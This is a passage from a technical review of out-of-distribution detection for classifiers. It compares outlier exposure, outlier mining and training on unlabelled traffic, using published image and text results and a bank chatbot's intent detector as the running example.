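Bitterwolf and colleagues call two novelty scores equivalent if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Equivalent scores rank all inputs the same way, so they have the same AUROC and error rates. The probability r(x) is a strictly increasing function of p_in(x) / p_aux(x), so an ideal binary head, extra category or energy score ranks inputs by this ratio. So does a detector that divides the likelihood under a generative model trained on in-scope data by the likelihood under one trained on outliers.

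A detector that uses only the density of in-scope data also has an implicit set of outliers. Uniform noise has a constant density, and dividing p_in(x) by a constant doesn't change the ranking, so this detector is equivalent to one that separates in-scope data from uniform noise. The same holds for a language model that scores texts of a fixed length by how predictable they are, with random word strings as the noise. Bank messages are easy to tell from random word strings, and learning to do so teaches a detector little about mortgages. This may be one reason Arora and colleagues found the language model's score weaker than maximum softmax probability when they withheld categories.

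Bitterwolf and colleagues tested noise outliers by training a binary network to separate CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise. Its AUROC was 100% on noise, 71% on house numbers, 47% on CIFAR-100 and 35% on classrooms. They attributed the differences between the three real-image results to chance, because real images almost never occur in uniform noise, so the training did not control the network's scores on them.

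They then used a much more sensible source of outliers, OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs. The table gives the share of novel images missed when the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10. (The combined score multiplies the binary head's r(x) by the top category probability.)

| Detector | Held-out OpenImages | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no outliers | 63.7% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
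| Binary head | 0.04% | 4.7% | 77.5% |
| Binary head combined with top category probability | 0.6% | 8.6% | 58.8% |
| Uniform loss | 3.5% | 9.6% | 54.1% |

The binary head learned to recognise OpenImages almost perfectly, but it missed more CIFAR-100 pictures than a classifier trained without outliers. With CIFAR-100 in scope and CIFAR-10 as the novel set, its AUROC was 48%, slightly worse than guessing, while the ordinary classifier reached 76%. OpenImages covers a huge range of subjects, but that breadth did not prevent the failure. The network may have learned to tell OpenImages photographs from CIFAR ones by differences such as how they were cropped and shrunk, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

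These results favour scores that combine scope with confidence about the category, despite their false alarms on double requests. A score based on r(x) alone avoids those false alarms but depends entirely on the training outliers. Confidence about the category comes from in-scope data, so it still provides some information when the outliers are uninformative. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the combined score as the safest choice when the operator doesn't know what novelties to expect.

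A comparison of two papers suggests how much the source of training outliers can matter. With the uniform loss, CIFAR-10 in scope and CIFAR-100 as the novel set, Bitterwolf and colleagues' network missed 54.1% of novel pictures after training with outliers from OpenImages. Wang and colleagues used the same network design with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and missed 29.4%. Both CIFAR sets were drawn from Tiny Images, so its pictures look similar to theirs. The training procedures also differed, so the outliers may not account for the whole gap.

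### The bias argument and its reply

The argument that outlier exposure biases a detector toward the novelties it has seen can be set out in three premises:

1. Training controls the novelty score only for text that resembles in-scope examples or training outliers.
2. Much of the novel text that arrives in use does not resemble the training outliers.
3. The score of that text therefore depends on whichever features the network used to separate its two training sets.

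If so, the detector catches novel text that resembles the training outliers in those features and misses novel text that resembles supported requests in them. For example, if the bank's training outliers are Wikipedia sentences, a network could use the same kind of shortcut that was possible with TREC and accept any short question, or any message containing "I" or "my". It would then catch a paragraph about a medieval battle but miss the question about a 30-year mortgage.

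The premises do not prove that the detector will fail, because a network may extrapolate well. The bank cannot avoid extrapolation anyway, since a detector trained without outliers must extrapolate to every novel message. The argument also requires that several different rules fit the training data about equally well, and that training produces one that misclassifies the messages customers actually send.

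Defenders of outlier exposure reply that diverse outliers leave fewer such rules. If the bank adds questions from a cookery forum to its outliers, the detector can no longer separate the two sets by whether a message is a question. If the bank also adds emails that customers sent to a phone company, the words "I" and "my" no longer separate them either. As the outliers become more varied, the features that still separate all of them from supported requests should come closer to describing the requests themselves. Those features should then also separate supported requests from kinds of message missing from the training set.

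Training on outliers works only if every misleading feature of supported requests also occurs in some of the outliers, the network learns a general description of supported requests instead of a separate rule for each kind of outlier, and the novel text differs from supported requests in the remaining features. Recipes and phone complaints, used as outliers, meet these conditions for a question about television. They don't meet them for the mortgage question, because "mentions an interest rate" still separates many supported requests from every outlier. Only outliers that sound like banking requests would remove that difference, and collecting them risks contamination.

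The two sides therefore disagree more about what the outliers contain than about how training works. Results from the same detector could support the reply on text far from the detector's scope and the bias argument on text near it.

### A detector that learned the wrong colour rule

Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, built an image task in which two rules fit the same training data. They made copies of handwritten digits in seven colours and counted every red digit, and the digit one in any colour, as in scope. Any other digit, such as a green seven, was novel.

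A network trained with coloured handwritten letters as a broad set of outliers reached an AUROC of 98%, while one trained with only the blue novel digits as outliers reached 75%. The second network could fit its training data with either the intended rule, "neither red nor a one", or the narrower rule, "blue and not a one", and nothing in the data favoured the intended rule.

To find out what each network had learned, Liznerski and colleagues trained a generator to change a novel image as little as possible until the detector accepted it. For the network trained with letters as outliers, the generator turned digits red or into ones, as it should. For the network trained with blue digits as outliers, it roughly did this to a blue zero, but its changes to a cyan five and a yellow eight did not produce anything that looked in scope. They concluded that the second network was biased toward treating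 blue as the sign of novelty and had failed to generalise to other colours.

The network probably also picked up something about colours other than blue. Blue makes up a sixth of the novel digits, since there are six colours other than red. A detector that flagged only the blue digits and gave everything else the same score would have an AUROC of 1/6 + (5/6) × 0.5, or about 58%, while the network reached 75%. Still, a detector trained with no outliers averaged 77% across seven tasks of this type, so the narrow outliers may have added very little.

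The experiment shows that a detector trained on narrow outliers can learn the wrong rule, but it doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because one set of outliers also contained letters and the other digits. Training on only blue letters, or on digits in several colours, would have separated the two explanations.

A text classifier could face the same ambiguity. If every training outlier at the bank is about insurance, the rules "mentions insurance" and "is not one of the ten supported requests" fit the training data equally well. A pretrained language model might favour the second rule more than a small image network would, but we cannot infer how much more from the coloured digits.

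### Outliers that help with one novelty and hurt with another

Training on a narrow range of outliers can make a detector worse. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained on in-scope data alone with versions that also trained on one kind of labelled anomaly. The experiments used pictures of clothing, satellite images and recordings of radio signals, but no text.

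They define a detector's scoring bias as the gap between the share of novel items it catches and the largest share that any detector of its type could catch at the same false alarm rate. Nobody knows that maximum, but it cancels out when one detector's bias is subtracted from another's. The result is the relative scoring bias of two scores s and s′:

ξ(s, s′) = TPR(s′, τ′) − TPR(s, τ)

TPR is the share of novel items caught, and the thresholds τ and τ′ give both detectors the same false alarm rate. If s comes from the detector trained without outliers and s′ from the one trained with them, a positive ξ means that the outliers helped. (The name is unfortunate, because a large positive "bias" is good news for the second detector.)

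Ye and colleagues also worked out how many test examples are enough to estimate ξ to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If a fraction α of the examples is novel, the number grows as

(1 / (α² × ε²)) × log(1/δ)

Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of examples required, and so does halving the share of novel examples when that share is already small. The full bound is very cautious. For an error of 5 percentage points, 95% confidence and a test set that is 10% novel, its first term alone is about five million examples. In simulations, the estimates stabilized at around 10,000.

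This result is about measurement, and it assumes that the novel examples in the test are a random sample of those the detector will receive. The bank does not have such a sample.

In the clothing experiment, pictures of tops were in scope. The baseline, Deep SVDD, trains a network to place in-scope items close to a fixed point and uses the distance from that point as the novelty score. Deep SAD also pushes labelled outliers away from the point. Ye and colleagues trained both methods on 6,000 tops. In the first two versions of the experiment, they also gave Deep SAD 600 outliers, either shirts, which look like tops, or sneakers, which do not. A third version used an equal mixture of shirts and sneakers. The table shows the share of each kind of clothing caught at a false alarm rate of 5%, averaged over 100 runs.

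| Novel item | No outliers | Shirts as outliers | Sneakers as outliers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

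Training on shirts made the detector much better at catching pullovers and coats, which it had not been trained on, but much worse at catching boots (ξ = −63 percentage points), trousers and sneakers. The average share caught across the eight kinds of clothing other than shirts rose only from 38% to 40%, so the average alone would have hidden these large changes.

Training on sneakers did much less damage. The detector got better at catching sandals, boots and bags and stayed about the same on everything else. It still caught only 11% of shirts and 13% of pullovers, the items closest to tops.

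The other data followed a similar pattern. In the radio recordings, the baseline caught 99% of both kinds of wideband attack and almost none of the narrowband ones. After training on one kind of narrowband attack, which resembled normal signals, Deep SAD caught 93% of the other narrowband kind, but its detection of the two wideband attacks fell to 38% and 50%. Training on a wideband attack left the wideband results near 100% and the narrowband results near zero. In the satellite images, training on outliers that resembled the in-scope soil raised detection of red soil from 67% to 92% but lowered detection of soil with vegetation stubble from 40% to 19%.

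Ye and colleagues suggest that outliers close to in-scope data change the score more because the network has to reshape it to separate similar inputs. That would explain both the large gains in near-scope detection and the large losses in far-from-scope detection. Near-scope outliers caused the largest changes in both, so an operator has to choose which kind of detection to favor.

Mixing the two kinds of outlier mostly resolved the dilemma. The detector kept its gains on pullovers and coats and caught 95% of boots. But it caught only 5% of trousers, fewer than with either kind of outlier alone. This fits the bias argument, since trousers were fairly unlike both shirts and sneakers. The rest of the column fits the reply, since training on just two kinds of outlier improved detection of five kinds that the detector had not seen.

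Similarly, training a bank's detector on unsupported banking requests might improve its detection of mortgage questions but weaken its detection of recipes. The risk may be smaller for a pretrained text classifier, which starts with features that already separate recipes from banking. Ye and colleagues trained their networks on only one class of in-scope data, so those networks also lacked the category confidence that helped Bitterwolf and colleagues' detectors. The bank should still compare detection before and after adding outliers, separately for each kind of novel message.

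### What the guarantees cover

Two mathematical results address how well training on outliers generalises to other novelties. Wang and colleagues' bound, in simplified form, is

loss in use ≤ lowest possible loss on in-scope data and training outliers + λ × L × W + sampling error

W is the Wasserstein distance between the training outliers and the real novelties, the smallest average distance the outliers would have to move to match the distribution of the novelties. L is the fastest rate at which the outlier loss can change as the input changes. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

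More outliers from the same source therefore reduce only the sampling error. If the bank uses ten million Wikipedia sentences instead of 100,000, the part of that error due to the outliers falls by a factor of ten, but W stays the same. The bank needs different outliers to reduce W.

The bound can't be calculated, though, because W depends on novelties that haven't arrived yet. L may also be large for a deep network, which would make the bound true but too loose to be useful.

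Wang and colleagues turned the result into a training method. For each outlier, the method searches for the small change to the network's internal representation that most increases the outlier loss, then trains on the changed version. If the changes can move the representations by at most ρ on average, the distance in the bound falls from W to W − ρ, or to zero if ρ is larger than W. But a larger ρ also increases the bound's first term, because the network has to perform well on a wider set of outliers.

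On images, the method missed fewer novel pictures than ordinary outlier exposure. Averaged over five novel sets, the share missed fell from 4.7% to 2.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 43.1% to 29.7% for CIFAR-100. The relative gain was smaller on the harder, near-scope test of a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 pictures, where the share missed fell from 29.4% to 25.5%. Training could fail altogether when Wang and colleagues combined a very large ρ with large steps in the search.

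Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) support the reply to the bias argument with a theorem in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*. They prove that a more diverse set of outliers gives an upper bound on detection error that is no higher than the bound for a less diverse set. Here "more diverse" means that the larger set contains every kind of outlier in the smaller one and adds new kinds, and that every outlier is truly out of scope. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether film reviews make better outliers than Wikipedia sentences, or whether coloured letters make better ones than blue digits.

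The proof considers all the detectors that do best on the training data. Adding a new kind of outlier rules out some of them, so the worst remaining detector is no worse than the worst one before. The proof assumes that any detector that does best with the new outliers included also does best without them, which holds if some detector can get everything right.

If the network can represent any rule, then under this argument a detector is only guaranteed to catch the kinds of novelty that the training outliers cover. Suppose one in ten of the bank's messages is novel, and the training outliers cover the kinds that make up 30% of those novel messages. The worst detector that is still perfect on the training data accepts all the other novel messages, so it is wrong on 7% of messages overall. Adding a kind of outlier that accounts for another 10% of the novel messages lowers this to 6%. The reply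 to the bias argument claims that features transfer from one kind of novelty to another, but this calculation doesn't include any such transfer.

Yao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with points on a plane. The in-scope data form three clusters, and the outliers come from either 10 or 1,000 clusters elsewhere. The network detects only some of the novel region with 10 outlier clusters and does much better with 1,000. But a thousand clusters can cover much of a plane, while no practical collection of outliers could cover the possible messages to a bank nearly as well.

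The theorem is also compatible with the harm Ye and colleagues found. By the same reasoning, adding outliers to training that had none can never raise the worst-case error, yet training on shirts as outliers cut the detection of boots from 92% to 29%. The bound applies to the worst detector that fits the data, which need not be the one that training produces. Training without outliers happened to produce a detector that was good at detecting boots, and adding the shirts produced a worse one.

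## Choosing existing text as training outliers

A bank's cheapest source of training outliers is existing text, such as encyclopedia articles, old novels or forum posts. Three properties of such a corpus could affect the detector: its size, its diversity (how many kinds of text it contains) and its closeness to scope (how much the text resembles supported requests). Their effects are hard to separate because the three tend to rise together. A larger corpus usually covers more subjects and is more likely to include something about money.

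### Size

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the size of the outlier pool mattered little for images. Their largest pool held 80 million small pictures, but they fine-tuned so briefly that they often used only about 1% of them. When they limited the pool to 50,000 pictures, detection got only slightly worse. Wang and colleagues' bound predicts roughly this, since extra examples from the same source reduce only the sampling error.

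But 50,000 examples is still a lot. A bank that collects outliers by hand may have only a hundred, and with so few, an extra batch can make a big difference.

### Diversity

To test the effect of outlier diversity, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with pictures from some of the CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of rejections that are correct and recall is the share of novel inputs caught. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on how common novel inputs are. Their tests had one novel picture for every five in-scope ones, so random guessing would score about 17%.

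Ten outlier classes gave an average area of 78.5%, 30 classes gave 85.1% and 50 gave 85.3%. Further classes added almost nothing. (The same kind of classifier reached 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with outliers from the 80 million pictures.)

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that diversity matters and not just size. However, they don't say whether they kept the total number of pictures fixed when they went from 10 CIFAR-100 classes to 30. Each class has 500 training pictures, so the total could have tripled from 5,000 to 15,000. Another of their results is harder to explain by size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures but only ten kinds of object, and a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when they used CIFAR-10 as its outliers.

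The evidence on text comes from a single substitution. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the film-review classifier with outliers from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, instead of the Wikipedia sentences in WikiText-2. The average AUROC was 90.1% with the books and 89.3% with Wikipedia.

The books may have helped a little more than this suggests. The paper's appendix lists the mismatched false alarm rate of 25.3%, mentioned earlier, next to an average AUROC of 90.07%, so both figures probably come from the Gutenberg run. Either way, two corpora with very different subjects and styles worked about equally well. But both are mainly edited prose, and most of the test text was far from the classifier's scope. The result gives a bank little reason to prefer novels to encyclopedias, and it doesn't show whether either would help with mortgage questions.

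### Closeness to scope

Training outliers can resemble the in-scope text or the novel text that arrives later, and the two kinds of resemblance have different effects. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training outliers need not resemble the later novelties. They trained a classifier of house numbers with ordinary photographs as outliers, then tested it on icons and emojis, which look like neither house numbers nor photographs. Training with the outliers reduced the false alarm rate at 95% detection from 11.4% to 0.3%. House numbers are a very narrow class of picture, so a network that has seen some counterexamples may easily tell almost anything else apart from them.

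The outliers' resemblance to in-scope data mattered more. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues preprocessed the outliers to look more like in-scope text. They explain that a network may otherwise learn only an easy cue that separates the two sets. Suppose customers type in lower case and leave out the full stop, while every Wikipedia sentence starts with a capital letter and ends with a full stop. A detector could then fit its training data perfectly by checking the punctuation. Lowercasing the outliers and removing their full stops is a simple way to block this shortcut, though it leaves others, such as sentence length.

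They also tried giving more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network. This improved detection of the hardest novelties but slightly worsened detection of simple ones, such as noise. Ye and colleagues found a much larger trade-off of this kind when they used shirts as outliers.

The pool's size and diversity did not make up for a lack of close outliers. As reported earlier, exposure barely changed the false alarm rate on the nearest image novelties. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, exposure to outliers from the pool of 80 million pictures lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 34.3% to 32.6%. Similarly, a bank could use all of Wikipedia as outliers and still have almost no sentences that sound like a customer asking for a service the bank doesn't offer.

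### Collecting out-of-scope requests on purpose

Larson and colleagues collected outliers of this kind for CLINC150. They paid crowd workers 20 cents a task to write messages to a digital assistant, and collected 22,500 supported queries of 150 types and 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Workers wrote some of the out-of-scope queries by mistake, when they tried to write a supported type but produced something that fitted none of them. They wrote the others in response to prompts based on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries from any one prompt. The out-of-scope queries include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

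Only about 69% of the queries written for the out-of-scope prompts were out of scope. Someone who knew all 150 supported types had to check each query and remove the rest, which would otherwise have contaminated the outliers. A bank with ten supported types would probably lose fewer queries, but it would still need to check them.

Larson and colleagues then trained classifiers with an extra category for out-of-scope queries, using either 100 or 250 training outliers. They also trained them with 100 outliers and only half of the supported queries. The table shows four of their seven classifiers. BERT is a pretrained transformer, MLP is a small network that takes ready-made sentence embeddings as input, Rasa is a platform for building assistants, and FastText averages the embeddings of short word sequences.

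| Classifier | Novel queries caught, 100 outliers | Same, with half the supported queries | Novel queries caught, 250 outliers | In-scope accuracy, 100 and 250 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40.3% | 40.9% | 59.2% | 96.9%, 96.7% |
| MLP | 47.4% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 93.5%, 94.1% |
| Rasa | 45.3% | 55.0% | 66.0% | 91.5%, 90.9% |
| FastText | 9.7% | 23.2% | 32.2% | 89.0%, 89.2% |

Adding 150 training outliers raised the share of novel queries that BERT detected by 19 points and lowered its in-scope accuracy by only 0.2 points. Detection rose by about 15 points for each of the three classifiers not shown. BERT still missed two in five novel queries.

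Larson and colleagues suggest that the ratio of supported queries to outliers matters, because most classifiers also caught more novel queries when supported ones were scarcer. That would be a less interesting improvement, since an operator can get a similar effect by lowering the threshold. The ratio may account for much of FastText's gain, but probably not that of BERT, which seems to have learned something from the added outliers themselves. Halving the supported queries lowered the ratio from 150 supported queries per outlier to 75, and BERT's recall rose by less than a point. Adding 150 outliers instead lowered the ratio to 60, not much further, and recall rose by 19 points.

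A hundred outliers may be more useful for setting a threshold than for training. Larson and colleagues trained BERT on supported queries alone, then chose a threshold for its top probability using validation data that included 100 out-of-scope queries. It caught 52.3% of novel queries, with an in-scope accuracy of 96.2%. When they trained BERT on 100 outliers, it caught 40.3%, with an in-scope accuracy of 96.9%. The two detectors balance misses and false alarms differently, so these results don't show which one ranks messages better. But the detector with the threshold caught 12 percentage points more of the novel queries, and its in-scope accuracy was only 0.7 points lower, a tradeoff many operators would accept.

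Larson and colleagues also tested whether Wikipedia sentences could make up for the shortage of real out-of-scope queries. They trained a separate detector that decided only whether a query was in scope. One version used the 250 outliers and a sample of 1,000 supported queries. The other used all 15,000 supported queries and an equal number of outliers, made up of the same 250 and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences.

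| Classifier | Novel queries caught, 250 outliers and 1,000 supported queries | Novel queries caught, Wikipedia sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 46.5% | 40.4% |
| MLP | 52.8% | 32.4% |
| CNN | 25.6% | 39.7% |
| Support vector machine | 32.2% | 37.7% |
| FastText | 22.7% | 31.4% |

Larson and colleagues say that the Wikipedia sentences appear to help. The sentences improved in-scope accuracy for every classifier except FastText, and they helped the three weaker classifiers catch more novel queries. But the two strongest classifiers caught fewer, even though the share of outliers in the training data had risen from a fifth to half.

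The density-ratio account explains how this can happen. Few Wikipedia sentences resemble a customer's query, so near such a query the number of outliers hardly changes while the number of supported queries rises fifteenfold, and the best prediction moves toward "in scope". Because the number of supported queries changed too, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of Wikipedia alone. Still, nearly 15,000 sentences of the wrong kind did not get BERT close to the 59.2% it reached with just the 250 real queries and an extra category. (Some later methods combine open-domain sentences with outliers made by mixing the features of in-scope text.)

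### Training on one outside domain and testing on another

An operator may have one kind of outside text but expect to receive other kinds. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied this situation in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and let it decline to answer when it was likely to be wrong.

The decision came from a calibrator, a small second classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is correct. Its seven features were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Kamath and colleagues trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one of five other question collections. They tested it on an equal mixture of questions from SQuAD and another of the five, and averaged the results over all 20 pairs of training and test collections.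 The table shows the share of questions each system could answer while getting 80% of its answers right.

| Method | Questions answered at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.2% |
| Same, with the outside questions added to the model's own training | 51.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and one outside collection | 56.1% |
| Best possible with this model | 74.9% |

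The outside questions added 2.4 points, or about 190 of the 8,000 test questions, but most of the calibrator's advantage came without them.

Kamath and colleagues also found that the gain was larger when the training and test collections were similar. Training on either TriviaQA or SearchQA, which both take their passages from web snippets, helped with the other. Training on NewsQA, which uses passages from news articles, helped with both. No collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. These results are evidence from text for the main premise of the bias argument, that training on outliers helps most with novelties that resemble them.

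The calibrator may have relied partly on passage length as a style shortcut. Without that feature, the share of questions answered fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Length has some bearing on whether the model is right, because long passages contain more possible answers. But Kamath and colleagues note that length also varies greatly between domains, and a calibrator could use it to guess which collection a question came from.

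This result is limited evidence about novelty detectors because the calibrator isn't one. The model answered 40% to 50% of the questions correctly in most of the outside collections, so Kamath and colleagues wanted it to answer some of them, whereas a bank wants to reject every request for a service it doesn't offer. A test closer to the bank's problem used questions that look like ordinary SQuAD questions but have no answer in the passage. The system scored 54.0% when the calibrator had to identify these questions, against 48.9% for always giving the most common response. Training on a different domain gave the calibrator little ability to recognize them.

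### Selecting the hardest outliers from a large pool

If useful outliers are rare in a general corpus, a program can search for them. Suppose the bank downloads ten million forum posts. Most are about football, cooking or holidays, and after a short period of training the detector already rejects them confidently, so training on them further has almost no effect. Outlier mining instead trains the detector on the posts it does not yet reject confidently.

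Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, mined outliers for image classifiers with an extra "none of these" category. Before each pass through the training data, they drew 400,000 pictures from the pool and ranked them by the current probability of the extra category, starting with those that looked most in scope. They skipped a fraction q of the list and trained on the next 100,000 pictures as outliers. The network trains on the hardest quarter when q = 0 and the easiest quarter when q = 0.75. They also altered some outliers slightly to fool the detector during training, because their main goal was to resist deliberate tampering.

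The next table gives the share of unaltered novel pictures that the detector missed when it accepted 95% of in-scope pictures, for different values of q.

| In-scope images | q = 0 | q = 0.125 | q = 0.25 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.07% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.4% | 26.9% | 32.4% | 32.3% | 38.6% |

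Harder outliers were always better for house numbers, but the very hardest were not the best for the two CIFAR sets. Chen and colleagues attribute this to near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures in the pool, which came first in the ranking. With a different pool that had far fewer near-duplicates, choosing the hardest outliers (q = 0) worked best for all three datasets.

A bank that mined a public forum for outliers would have the same problem. The posts closest to its supported requests would include "how do I change my PIN?" and "what's the routing number for my bank?", which are supported requests. Even if only one post in 10,000 is a supported request, mining will select it and the detector will be trained to reject it. The bank would need to skip the closest posts or have someone check them.

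On CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues' detector missed 32.3% of novel pictures, compared with 51.5% when they trained it the same way on randomly chosen outliers. That result uses q = 0.5, which they chose on separate validation data, although q = 0.125 did better. However, every value of q they tested beat random selection on CIFAR-100, including the one that selected the easiest quarter of the pool. If hard outliers were the whole explanation, the easiest quarter should have done worse than a random sample, as it did on CIFAR-10. Switching to a cleaner pool reduced misses on CIFAR-100 from 32.3% to 15.5%, which is about as much as mining the original pool did.

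This kind of mining is greedy because it relies on the current detector's ranking. If the detector is confidently wrong about a region of the data, mining may never select outliers from that region. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) instead uses a standard technique called Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over possible boundaries between in-scope pictures and outliers. Before each pass through the training data, it draws one boundary at random, selects the outliers closest to it, trains on them and updates the distribution. When the boundary's position is uncertain, successive draws differ, so the method tries outliers that a single best guess would not have selected. Ming and colleagues report that this reduced the miss rate for novel pictures by 42.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.2% on CIFAR-100, relative to greedy mining.

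### Moving outliers beyond the corpus

Mining can only select outliers that are already in the pool. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DivOE, a method that alters some of the given outliers. For each selected picture, DivOE makes a series of small changes to the pixels, each chosen to increase the outlier loss, and keeps the total change within a set limit. This produces an outlier on which the network is overconfident. The network then trains on a mixture of altered and original outliers. The originals still help, since altering every outlier could make detection worse.

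Zhu and colleagues compared the methods by fine-tuning already trained classifiers. The figures are again the share of novel pictures missed when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform loss, no selection | 13.8% | 27.7% | 61.9% |
| Energy loss, no selection | 18.2% | 27.9% | 66.9% |
| Greedy mining | 17.8% | 27.6% | 66.3% |
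| POEM | 17.8% | 26.5% | 67.8% |
| DivOE | 11.7% | 24.8% | 60.1% |

DivOE improved on ordinary outlier exposure by 1.8 to 2.9 points. The mining methods did much worse than expected from their own papers. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both missed more novel pictures than the uniform loss with no selection. POEM trains with the energy loss, so its fairest comparison is with the second row, against which it gained 0.3 and 1.4 points on the CIFAR sets and lost 0.9 on ImageNet. Brief fine-tuning may give mining too little time to work, and Zhu and colleagues also proposed the best-performing method. Still, the results suggest that the benefit of mining depends heavily on the training procedure and the pool.

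Chen, Ming, Zhu and their colleagues tested these methods only on images. Mining should transfer to text fairly easily, because it only requires a score for each candidate. Extrapolation is harder because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. A program would have to alter the network's internal representation of the text instead, as Wang and colleagues' method does with images. A small change to a text can also change whether it is in scope. For example, replacing "mortgage" with "credit card" in "what rate would I pay on a mortgage?" may turn a novel message into a supported one. Zhu and colleagues rely on altered outliers remaining outliers, which is reasonable when the alteration is a little noise on a photograph, but less so for text.

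### Learning from unlabelled customer messages

Once the bank's assistant is running, its customers supply realistic outliers every day. These arrive mixed with supported requests, and nobody has labelled which is which. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, proposed a method called WOODS that trains on this mixture directly. They model the traffic as

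p_wild = (1 − π) × p_in + π × p_out

where π is the share of novel inputs. The method also needs a set of labelled in-scope examples. It looks for the detector that accepts as little of the traffic as possible, subject to two limits. The false alarm rate on the labelled examples must not exceed α, and the classification error must not exceed τ.

It may seem odd to reward a detector for rejecting traffic that is mostly in scope. It works because the share of traffic accepted equals

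(1 − π) × (1 − false alarm rate) + π × miss rate

and the limit on false alarms prevents the first term from falling very far. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 supported messages and 200 novel ones in a day, and allows 5% false alarms. Any permitted detector must accept at least 9,500 of the supported messages. One that also misses 100 novel messages accepts 9,600 in total, and one that misses none accepts 9,500. Minimising the total therefore favours the second detector, though nobody has told the program which messages are novel. It also means that training has no reason to stop short of the full 5%, so the bank should choose α with care.

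Counts of accepted messages don't change smoothly with the network's weights, so Katz-Samuels and colleagues replace them with smooth losses. They enforce the two limits with the augmented Lagrangian method, which penalizes the network for breaking a limit and increases the penalty if the violations continue.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also prove, for two categories, that the detector's loss on novel inputs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most a sampling error proportional to 1/π, where π is the share of traffic that is novel. This factor is 10 when 10% of the traffic is novel and about 50 for the bank, where 2% is. The sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so the bank would need about 25 times as many examples to get the same guarantee as at 10%. They acknowledge that the error may not shrink at all for an unrestricted deep network, but argue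 that their training procedure restricts the network enough.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, describe a method called SAL ("separate and learn"), which first picks out likely outliers from the unlabelled mixture, then trains a classifier to distinguish them from the labelled in-scope data. They prove that under their assumptions the first step makes few errors, and that this limits the errors of the final detector. At the bank, recipes and television questions would be easy to pick out, but mortgage questions would be hard, because separating them from supported questions about interest rates is the problem the bank originally wanted to solve.

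Both methods depend on the labelled examples having the same distribution as the supported messages in the traffic. A bank might train its first classifier on requests written by crowd workers, as in CLINC150, while its real customers use slang, make typing errors and ask for two things at once. WOODS trains the detector to accept less of the traffic while keeping false alarms on the labelled examples below a limit. If those examples contain no slang, the detector can reject slang without raising the measured false alarm rate. WOODS could therefore train it to reject supported requests written in ways the bank did not anticipate. Adding a random sample of real messages to the labelled set would reduce this risk, but would require some labelling.

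The novel messages in the traffic must also resemble those that arrive later. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call this the stationary setting and tested with and without it. On CIFAR-100, they report that the share of novel images missed was 48.1 percentage points lower with WOODS than with a strong method trained only on in-scope data, and 7.4 points lower than with outlier exposure.

The set-up of the main tests makes the second figure less impressive. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, a 2025 thesis that also covers SAL, follows the WOODS set-up. To test on photographs of house numbers, for instance, it mixes house numbers into the unlabelled data, where they make up 10% of the examples. The detector therefore trains on unlabelled examples of the same kind of novelty it will meet in the test, while ordinary outlier exposure has to generalise from a different source. This may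 still be a realistic advantage for a bank, since customers who ask about mortgages this month will probably ask about them next month too. But the figure is weaker evidence that the detector would catch a kind of request that no customer has made before.

These experiments all use images, with a higher share of novel inputs than many assistants would receive. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests methods on photographs of plant diseases, calls the assumption behind WOODS the most realistic of any method it covers, but about half of the unlabelled data in its test is novel. At that share, the bank would receive about 10,000 novel messages a day instead of 200.

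## Outliers constructed from in-scope examples

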